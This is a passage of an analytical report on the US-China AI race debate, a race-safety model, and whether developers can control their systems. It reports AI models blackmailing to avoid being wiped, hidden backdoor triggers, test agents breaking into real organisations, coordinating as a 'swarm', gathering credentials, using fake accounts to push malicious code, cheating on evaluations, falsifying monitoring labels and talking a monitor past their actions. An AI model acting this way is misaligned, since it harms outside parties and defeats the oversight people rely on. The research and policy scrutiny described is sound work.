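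Concern about AI had shifted toward China before the hearing. According to Paul Triolo in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, policymakers in 2021 and 2022 at first wanted to prevent the misuse of advanced AI in general, but came to focus on China as a state that could misuse AI and might reach AGI first. The export controls of October 2022 followed.

People have since used competition with China to argue both for and against selling it chips, so the shared goal of beating China could not by itself settle the question for Congress. Transformer's history of the idea describes how Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted tighter controls on chips so that China would not get powerful AI first. Nvidia called the controls misguided and argued that America wins by sharing its technology. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, thought it better for Chinese AI systems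 to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own.

Opponents of safety rules have also appealed to competition with China. In 2024 they warned that a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI". Advertisements for the moratorium on state AI laws argued that "we can't let China get the upper hand", according to the legal and security website Lawfare. In the week of the hearing, the American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, announced it was spending at least a million dollars on advertising for the moratorium. Members who raised loss of control by talking about beating China were using an argument that companies were also using to avoid regulation.

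Some of these companies had been doing so for years. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer retells, Sam Altman was seeking billions of dollars in public money for OpenAI as early as 2017, and warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" that his company would have to match. One official later concluded that the warning was "just being used as a sales pitch".

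Researchers were worried about race rhetoric years before the hearing. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the dangers of an actual AI race from the dangers of describing AI development as one. Either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. They also looked for other descriptions that might encourage countries to cooperate.

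Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has since become blunter, writing in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. He thinks the real race to AGI is "between predominantly US-headquartered companies". Rendall and colleagues share much of this view, and compare the industry's lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside information exaggerated foreign threats because they stood to gain.

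Even if the AI race between the US and China is a fiction, it can become real if China believes in it. Samm Sacks was in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, whose first line describes AI as a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. This is a single remark by an unnamed person, but it describes a harm that nobody at the hearing considered.

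Nvidia profits from selling chips to China and Anthropic from slowing its Chinese competitors, but one of them may still be giving good advice. Some of the people who worried most about AGI chose to compete with China because they thought it would make AGI safer, so industry did not simply take over their concern. Transformer's account names Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford, among the people whose work led to the 2022 export controls.

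### When a lead makes AI safer

They could be right if a larger lead gives American developers more time to be careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model that helps show when this would work.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The risk then depends only on the winner's *s*, which is the probability that its AI works properly rather than causing a disaster.

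Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.9 and its rival has 0.5, and both know this. If the rival takes no precautions, it scores 0.5. The leader can stay ahead with a safety level of just under 0.4, which leaves about a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If the rival's capability is 0.8, the leader has to keep its safety level below 0.1 to stay ahead, and the chance of disaster rises to about 90 per cent. This is the best argument for chip controls as a safety measure, since anything that holds the rival back lets the leader be more careful.

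But a rival will take no precautions only if it badly wants to stop the leader from winning. In the model, this is a number called enmity, *e*. A team gets 1 point if its own AI works, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. At an enmity of 1, it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. Katzke and Futerman assumed this about the government that risks losing control of superintelligence because it fears that China will build it.

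Suppose the leader is ahead by *d* and chooses a safety level of *s*. To overtake it, the rival must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, which is then its chance of building an AI that works. If the rival lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*) points. It will hold back as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − *d*, meaning *s* is at most *d*/*e*. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of *d*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

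| Capabilities | Lead | Leader's safety if enmity is 1 | Leader's safety if enmity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Halving the enmity makes the leader twice as safe, as doubling its lead would. Supporters and critics of the China frame can both use this result. If export controls double the American lead from 0.1 to 0.2, but the hostility surrounding them doubles the enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety stays at 0.2.

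Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but in this calculation the trailing team decides whether to gamble. If China is behind, what matters is how much Chinese leaders would dread an American victory. Katzke and Futerman think Americans have given Chinese leaders good reason to dread it. In 2024, Amodei wrote that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and perhaps an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. A few speeches about a new Cold War at a House hearing add to the reasons for dread, though they would matter much less than Amodei's proposal and less than the chip controls themselves.

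Americans have not always thought that losing was as bad as a disaster. During the wartime race for the atomic bomb, which Ritchie Torres invoked at the hearing, scientists discussed whether the first test might destroy the Earth's atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who said it was better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. In the model, his enmity towards Nazi Germany would be below 1.

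The paper's formulas also give the average danger over many races. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and everyone knows them, two teams with an enmity of 1 have a 67 per cent chance of ending in disaster. Cutting the enmity to 0.5 lowers this to 42 per cent. With five teams and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 83 per cent.

Strangely, the chance of disaster for two teams with an enmity of 1 falls from 67 to 50 per cent if neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is close behind has a reason to take risks, and the leader has to take fewer precautions in response. Clark had told Moran that the intelligence agencies urgently needed to find out how advanced Chinese AI was, but in this model the race can become more dangerous when both sides have that kind of knowledge. Still, neither country is likely to sign an agreement without knowing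 what the other is doing, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues assume that skimping on precautions can cause a disaster, so these percentages are not evidence of how likely one is. They also list several simplifications, such as treating capabilities as known exactly and having the teams settle immediately on their final level of safety, but other assumptions matter more for the argument about China.

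The model assumes that safety always slows development. Clark denied this when Johnson asked him. thezvi thought Clark was right for the time being, but expected far more real trade-offs later. The model applies only to safety work that customers won't pay for.

It also assumes that the leader will use its whole lead for safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this hope part of his case for racing in June 2024, arguing that the United States could "cash in" some of a "healthy lead" to get safety right, and then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that his plan works only if China lets America reach superintelligence without going to war and the American government regards safety as an important goal. They see little sign that the Trump administration does. In September 2026, the president proclaimed, "WHOEVER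 WINS AI, WINS!", and a leader who believes that has no obvious reason to give up any of his lead.

Moving faster also doesn't necessarily create a lead. Thomas Mahnken had called China a fast follower, and thezvi pointed out that if America responds to each Chinese advance by speeding up, China can follow at the new speed and the gap stays the same. In the model, raising both capabilities by the same amount leaves the leader no safer. Controls on chips and better protection against theft could widen the gap, so Mahnken's case for them is stronger than his case for moving faster.

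The relevant gap is between the leader and the runner-up. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that the main race is among American companies, the runner-up is probably American. Holding DeepSeek back would then do little for the leader's safety, because the leader would still face an American competitor. An American law requiring every company to run the same tests would help more, since no company could gain by skipping them. Few members of a committee on China had reason to see the problem this way.

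Finally, no team in the model can decide to stop building. Armstrong and colleagues briefly suggest that teams could make agreements to escape a race to the bottom, but their model does not include any. Katzke and Futerman think rival governments could agree to stop, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

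### What members of Congress say about AGI and China

One hearing can't show whether members who talk about China usually go on to talk about losing control of AI. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers some broader evidence. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search the web for public statements on AI by every member of Congress, then GPT-4o to score each member on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about existential risk and how much they focused on China.

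The existential risk score was meant to measure fear for humanity, not just for the United States, so a member could not score highly merely by fearing China. On the China scale, 0 meant the member did not mention China or did not think it relevant. A 50 meant China was one reason among others for the member's views, and 100 meant that it was the only reason and that the member saw an AI race as a serious concern.

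Claude found no substantial quotations from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Few of the others took AGI seriously, and those who did were not noticeably more likely to belong to one party, though most of the members most worried about existential risk were Democrats. Members of both parties usually spoke about AI with China in mind, and the most conservative members were more likely than the most progressive ones to talk only about China.

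The post names 21 members of Congress who took AGI seriously: ten Republicans, ten Democrats and the independent senator Bernie Sanders. It briefly describes the kind of interest each had.

| | Total | At least some concern about safety | Only or mostly concerned about losing to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Democrats and Sanders | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The four Republicans in the middle column include Dan Crenshaw of Texas, whom the author described only as "maybe" concerned about safety. Nancy Mace of South Carolina, a clear example of the other group, said that if America fell behind China in the AI race, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison".

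These numbers count against the idea that competition with China leads naturally to worry about loss of control. Most of the Republicans on the list had come to take AGI seriously, but as something China might get first. Moran is an exception, since the author thought he was both concerned about safety and very focused on China. Krishnamoorthi and Tokuda are also listed as concerned about safety. Dunn is not on the list, although he asked Clark more directly than anyone else whether a machine might turn on him.

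Some members may also have worried about AI because they knew how it worked. Three of those with the strongest interest in AI safety had some technical training. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, had programmed neural networks as a physicist in the 1990s. Ted Lieu of California had a degree in computer science, and Don Beyer of Virginia was studying for a master's in machine learning at the age of 75.

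The study is rough. The author spent a few hundred dollars on it, wrote much of the code with AI, and called the scores noisy. The scores looked reasonable in spot checks, which also turned up at least one small mistake in the material Claude had collected. The highest China score combines a member's reasons with the seriousness of the race, so it is hard to say exactly what it measures. Tokuda's place on the list rests on "very limited public statements", which probably included her questions at this hearing, so the study may not be independent evidence in her case.

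More importantly, the study cannot establish causation. A conservative member may talk about China because he has always cared about it, and might have said nothing about AGI otherwise. Finding out whether the China frame changed anyone's mind would have required following the same members over time. One commenter who had recently started working in policy also warned that politicians can say they are concerned about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it.

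## Whether American developers can control their own systems

Jack Clark told Neal Dunn not to worry about his computer turning against him, because American companies study such behaviour and publish what they find. Anthropic has since trained Claude to stop blackmailing people in the test that Dunn had read about. But in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI discovered that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers without authorisation. The companies were slow to notice the break-ins.

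### What the blackmail test showed

The blackmail test was one of a set of experiments that Anthropic published in June 2025. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) described them as stress tests in simulated companies. They covered 16 models, according to Willison's *Agentic Misalignment*.

Each model worked as a company's email assistant and had a goal to pursue. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes the reasoning of a model whose goal was to serve American interests. New managers had other priorities and planned to wipe it. The model reasoned that it could not serve American interests once wiped, so it decided to use an executive's affair against him.

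Raja Krishnamoorthi told the committee that an AI named Alex "chose to save itself" by letting Kyle die. In the blackmail version, at least, the model's reasoning was that it had to keep running to finish its job. An AI can reason this way without valuing its own life, but that is hardly reassuring, since almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid being switched off.

Clark's account also needs correcting. He warned Nathaniel Moran about a system that "very occasionally tries to blackmail you". Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, as quoted by skybrian, later reported that Claude Opus 4 had done so up to 96 per cent of the time in a test. Clark may have been thinking of ordinary use, and his written statement said that Anthropic had not seen the behaviour in the real world. The test doesn't show how often it would happen there, because the researchers built an extreme situation to provoke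 it.

They also wanted a vivid result. A member of Anthropic's alignment team, quoted by Willison (2026), said the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers" that would make the risk feel real to them. The result had that effect on Dunn and Krishnamoorthi.

### How Anthropic trained the blackmail out

Kutasov and colleagues considered whether Anthropic had accidentally rewarded this behaviour during training. They concluded that the main problem was that nearly all the safety examples used to train Claude 4 were ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. Once the model was handling a company's email, it fell back on what it had learned from the text used in its first stage of training, which probably included science fiction about AIs that misbehave. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the researchers gave it a name other than Claude.

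The team then tried several kinds of extra training on Sonnet 4. They measured how often it misbehaved across three tests in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

| Extra training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI refusing similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | About 3% |
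| Nearly three times as much of that material | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas of their own | About 1% |

Examples of good behaviour had surprisingly little effect until they included reasons. The last row is the most encouraging because its material barely resembles the tests, with a person facing the dilemma and Claude only giving advice. It also used about one twenty-eighth as much text as the row above, and the resulting model did better on a broader check of its behaviour.

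Training on scenarios that closely resemble a test can produce a misleading score. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, and it then almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on them. Anthropic reported in 2026 that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5's score means little because it was also trained on such scenarios, but the later models' scores are better evidence of how they behave.

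In Clark's favour, less than a year after the hearing Anthropic could say roughly what had caused the fault and how to remove it, and it published the method for other developers to copy.

But Kutasov and colleagues wrote that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating, and that Anthropic's checks could not rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

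These two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that one obvious kind of training carried over badly and a few other kinds carried over well, at least in the situations they tried. A perfect score on blackmail doesn't show how Claude will behave when it has a different kind of task. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, which came after Anthropic adopted the new methods, attacked a real company.

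### Sleeper agents

Clark was drawing on *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, when he told Dunn that a developer could hide a trigger in a model. The researchers planted such triggers in models, one of which wrote vulnerable code when its instructions contained a particular year. They then put the models through standard safety training, but the hidden behaviour survived. It was most persistent in the largest models, and one technique intended to remove it taught some models to hide it better.

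The paper showed that if a model had such a trigger, ordinary safety training might leave it in place while making the model look safe. The researchers had put the trigger there themselves, so the paper did not show that a model would develop one by accident.

Detection has improved since then. Later in 2024, Anthropic researchers found that they could usually tell from these particular models' internal activity when the models were about to misbehave, though they warned that a model that had become deceptive on its own might look different. By December 2026 Anthropic based some of its monitors on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey wrote that they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, still listed among its limitations that some misbehaviour might appear only in certain contexts,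 as it does in a model with a hidden trigger, and be harder to find and more harmful than the company expected.

### The break-ins of 2026

On 10 August 2026, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked the Speaker of the House for hearings because OpenAI and Anthropic had announced that their test models had hacked other organisations. Ro Khanna was among the 19 members who signed the letter.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account of the more serious case. OpenAI ran several models with reduced safeguards to measure how well they could hack. The models were supposed to be cut off from the internet, and many of the agents were also supposed to work alone. Some of the 898 tasks may have been impossible, since OpenAI's models had never correctly solved 198 of them before the incident.

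The agents kept trying and found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, left messages for one another on a message board and got onto the internet. In July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a contractor from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), as cited by Jackson and Ford (2026) in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*.

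Most of the agents already had the answer they needed. They kept going because they wrongly believed that OpenAI's marking system would also check how they had found it. Much of the attack therefore could not have improved their scores. One agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", but weighed this against the goal of finding a solution. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access for what they called the "swarm".

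An OpenAI team had noticed an agent using the message board in late May, along with some forbidden internet access. The people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand its significance. They repaired the system and restarted the tests, and agents had rebuilt the board by 8 July. OpenAI traced the activity only after a security alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company conceded some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

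OpenAI could stop the agents once it understood what they were doing, so people had not permanently lost control of the system. It began ending the test runs, locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed other training. But for several weeks, nobody in a position to intervene knew that they needed to.

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations. In each, the instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but it did because somebody had configured the test wrongly. The letter to the Speaker said that these models had "left the testing environment", which misleadingly suggests an escape.

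The letter was right that Anthropic took months to notice. The earliest of the three cases dated from April, and Anthropic found them in late July. The two affected organisations it had managed to reach hadn't noticed either. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, in records its first search had missed.

The models differed in how they responded to evidence that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but continued, in some runs because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped when it realised its mistake. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then used what it obtained to access a security company's data. Early on, it had reasoned that this would be wrong if the internet was real, but then concluded that it was in a simulation.

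### How far publishing helps

In its July report, Anthropic largely accepted Mythos 5's account. It described the three cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the targets were simulated.

In September Anthropic withdrew that judgement. Its researchers had restarted the Mythos 5 run from different points and altered the evidence the model saw. Clearer signs that the targets were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual pieces of the evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5 that had not spent hours on the task, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had been interpreting the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

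OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes a similar change of view. The company first saw the break-in mainly as a security issue, and later as the result of models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

These corrections are good evidence for Clark's view that American companies will publish embarrassing research. Anthropic revised its account within six weeks and released the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check it. But the first report made the model look better than it was, so a company's first explanation of its own accident is not a good basis for reassuring a congressman.

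Companies also have reasons not to publish. In the autumn, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with unusually good access to the company's private data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, and a company trying to win a race will often have this reason to withhold evidence. As AI improves AI faster, evidence about it becomes more valuable to competitors, so Dunn will get to read less of it.

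### Misbehaviour outside the original tests

The break-ins all happened in hacking tests, with many of the usual safeguards off. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use. It found no sign that Claude had pursued a goal of its own, coordinated with other agents or tried to hide what it had done. In those respects Claude differed from the rogue army in Krishnamoorthi's film clip, though OpenAI's agents resembled it a little more.

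Wrongly configured tests don't explain every incident. The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise. In nine of 43 runs, the model acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that in one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving malicious code.

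METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It documented 44 incidents in which agents went beyond their tasks, deceived the people operating them, or both. On METR's hardest tests, 16 per cent of successful runs involved cheating. These figures appear in *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a summary by the advocacy group Secure AI Now, which adds that the agents often had permissions comparable to a human employee's. METR knew of no company with strict rules for human oversight of the agents' actions.

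Anthropic's newer models seem to behave better. In Anthropic's simulation of the situation in which Mythos 5 had attacked real systems, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

The reason for that drop is unclear, and XenoSpectrum reported that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether newer models have improved because of better training or because they can tell when someone is testing them. In Anthropic's simulated copy, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Such a test can't distinguish a model that has become more careful from one that has become better at recognising tests.

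### Whether the monitors would catch it

If training doesn't reliably prevent misbehaviour, companies need to catch it in time. Anthropic tried its newer monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. Those that watch a model live and can block its actions caught the behaviour reliably. Another set, which reads the model's written reasoning afterwards, caught two incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Models can also be unreliable when they help with monitoring. A 2026 post on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes models from several developers falsifying labels meant for monitoring.

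Anthropic nevertheless argued in its August risk report that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. A year earlier, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible".

METR's best guess in October was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence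 did. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it made no redactions.

This kind of safety is fragile because the models keep getting more capable. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Cheating by the models is one reason. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had run on the same setup. METR (2026) wrote that the model's score depended heavily on how the testers treated those attempts.

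Clark had warned Moran about a faulty model designing its successor. METR considered that danger in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

### What remains of "we can manage it at home"

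Clark's claim is strongest for faults a company has already found. Anthropic eliminated the blackmail seen in its test, and both companies could shut down their models once they knew about the break-ins. The claim fails for faults nobody has thought to look for. Anthropic admitted that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's.

Clark's claim may also have relied on the government's power over American companies, but two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that no federal agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the OpenAI incident. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined it had done so with OpenAI's consent. They wanted a federal body that could demand documents and testimony.

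It is still unclear whether companies would catch a serious fault they were not expecting, and better scores on the existing tests won't settle the question. Anthropic describes such tests as "only proxies for real-world misalignment". Outsiders could measure this more directly by planting realistic violations among the millions of records of what a company's agents do, without telling the monitoring team. They could then count how many the company caught and measure how long it took before someone with the authority to stop the agents did so. Anthropic has built a similar collection of records designed to slip past monitors, but it tests only the monitors, and people caused most of the delay in OpenAI's case. Nearly eight weeks passed between the first sighting of the message board and the alert that led OpenAI to act.

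## Whether China takes loss of control seriously, and whether a deal is possible

Thomas Mahnken suspected that there was "no parallel conversation going on in the PRC" about the risks of AI. Jack Clark said that DeepSeek tests its models for agreement with Communist Party doctrine and "does not do safety interventions beyond that", according to the hearing transcript. If they were right, Mark Beall's proposed talks with Beijing had little chance of succeeding, because Beijing would have no reason to accept limits on AI if it saw no danger in it. Clark was mostly right about DeepSeek, but evidence already public at the time showed that Mahnken was wrong about China.

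### What tests of DeepSeek found

Anthropic asked DeepSeek's updated R1 model 24 biological weapons questions that experts had rated as concerning. Clark wrote in his testimony that R1 refused to answer 4 of them, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. The sample is small, but if the models were equally likely to refuse, a gap as wide as 4 against 12 would occur by chance only about 3% of the time.

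The Claude models still answered about half the questions. Haley Stevens wrote in her questions for the record that American models "consistently refuse" such requests, and Clark repeated the figures in his reply without correcting her. Anthropic's standard was a refusal rate of 50 per cent, which one of the Claude models barely met.

R1 was more likely to answer, but its answers showed less knowledge. On tests about designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, it scored about 22 out of 100, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored over 80. R1 was about six months behind the best American models in most areas Anthropic tested. In September 2025, Clark conceded that the R1 models had no capabilities that would create "materially new national security risks".

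The one exception was the hardest questions from a test about biological weapons, on which the R1 models beat Anthropic's newest models. Clark had written in the same testimony that the government should take notice if a model outscored the best American ones on Anthropic's tests. One group of questions may not be enough to matter, but he never explained why this result didn't count.

All these tests concern misuse. Anthropic's blackmail experiment is better evidence about loss of control. In it, R1 resorted to blackmail in 79 per cent of runs and Claude Opus 4 in 96 per cent. Anthropic published those figures the week before the hearing, yet Clark told Neal Dunn that Americans wouldn't know about such behaviour if it occurred in Chinese models. That is true of models that Chinese companies don't release, but anyone can download R1 and test it.

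CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models at the end of September 2025. When its testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards, the updated R1 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on R1 were also about 12 times as likely as those built on American models to obey malicious instructions that the testers had planted in their tasks. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which wants foreigners to buy American AI, but other researchers can check its results because R1 is public.

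Clark was right that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak, but he went too far in saying that it had none apart from censorship, since R1 refused a few questions. He also wrote in September that DeepSeek had not publicly committed to the basics of responsible development, although it was one of 17 Chinese companies that had signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. His narrower complaint that DeepSeek had published no policy requiring it to test its models for dangerous capabilities was fair.

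Clark's concession about R1 doesn't apply to the Chinese models of 2026, because weak safeguards matter more when a model is more capable. By November, according to the joint report by two House chairmen, American businesses were choosing Chinese open-weight models partly because the models were nearly as good as the best. That month Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that people were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

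### The conversation in China

In September 2024, nine months before Mahnken spoke, a Chinese government standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework. It warned that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the party's senior leadership, that AI brought risks China had never faced before. He called for early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable".

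Chinese officials have long used "controllable" to describe technology that foreigners can't cut off or use for spying, so the word is ambiguous. Xi may have meant control by the party as much as control by humans. The framework's warning about machines seizing power is harder to read as being about party control.

Chinese scientists were also discussing loss of control with Western scientists. In March 2024 a group that included Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist, met Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell in Beijing. They agreed on several red lines, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. At the hearing fifteen months later, Beall described almost the same red line to Nathaniel Moran.

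In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two AI models had made working copies of themselves. A model from Meta succeeded in half the trials and one from Alibaba in 90 per cent. The researchers had told the models to do this, so the experiment did not test whether a model would try to copy itself without being told to.

Chinese officials went further after the hearing. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which Premier Li Qiang presented in Shanghai in July 2025, called for countries to test AI for risks and share information about threats, though much of it was about spreading the technology to poorer countries. In September the standards committee issued a second version of its framework that made preventing loss of control a principle.

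### Chinese rules and practice

None of these documents requires companies to do anything. The framework is guidance, the action plan is a diplomatic proposal, and the scientists spoke in a personal capacity.

China does have binding rules for AI. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the Chinese public have had to follow interim measures. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the government. American developers faced no such requirement at the time of the hearing. But the Chinese rules mainly govern a model's output, including whether it upholds "core socialist values", which supports Clark's description of DeepSeek's priorities. They also don't apply to a model that a company uses only internally, so a Chinese company could use a faulty model to design the next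 one without breaking them.

China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in February 2025. It is a network of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and at first it mostly represented China in international discussions.

Some of its members do test models for loss of control. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published danger thresholds. The laboratory then tested Chinese and American models for abilities such as deceiving people, copying themselves and doing AI research. Some reasoning models crossed an early-warning line for deception or self-copying, but none reached a red line. This was real safety work on dangers that Clark wanted CAISI to test for. However, the laboratory cannot stop DeepSeek from releasing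 a model that fails.

There was less evidence that Chinese companies took the risk seriously. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave DeepSeek and Zhipu failing grades in its AI Safety Index. The index relies heavily on what companies publish, which puts Chinese companies at a disadvantage because they are held accountable more through regulation than through public pledges. However, Zhipu had signed an international pledge in Seoul in 2024 to publish its plans for handling severe risks.

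Chinese officials and scientists clearly worry about loss of control, but it is much less clear that this worry has led any Chinese company to give something up. The evidence would be more convincing if a Chinese company delayed a valuable model, or a regulator refused to register one, because of how the model behaved when nobody was supervising it. OpenAI delayed some of its training, though only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

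### Where the talks stand

The two governments discussed AI at three summits between May and November 2026. At the first, in Beijing, they talked about guardrails and planned a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Bessent thought Beijing was interested because the United States was ahead, which may be part of the reason, but Chinese officials had been writing about these risks since at least 2024.

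On 20 September, Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security. He wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency", Sedensky (2026) reported in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. China's state news agency, Xinhua, said only that the two sides had discussed AI issues. The Americans kept chip controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

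Xi then visited Washington. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written as the summit ended, reported no formal AI agreement. The next day, both governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

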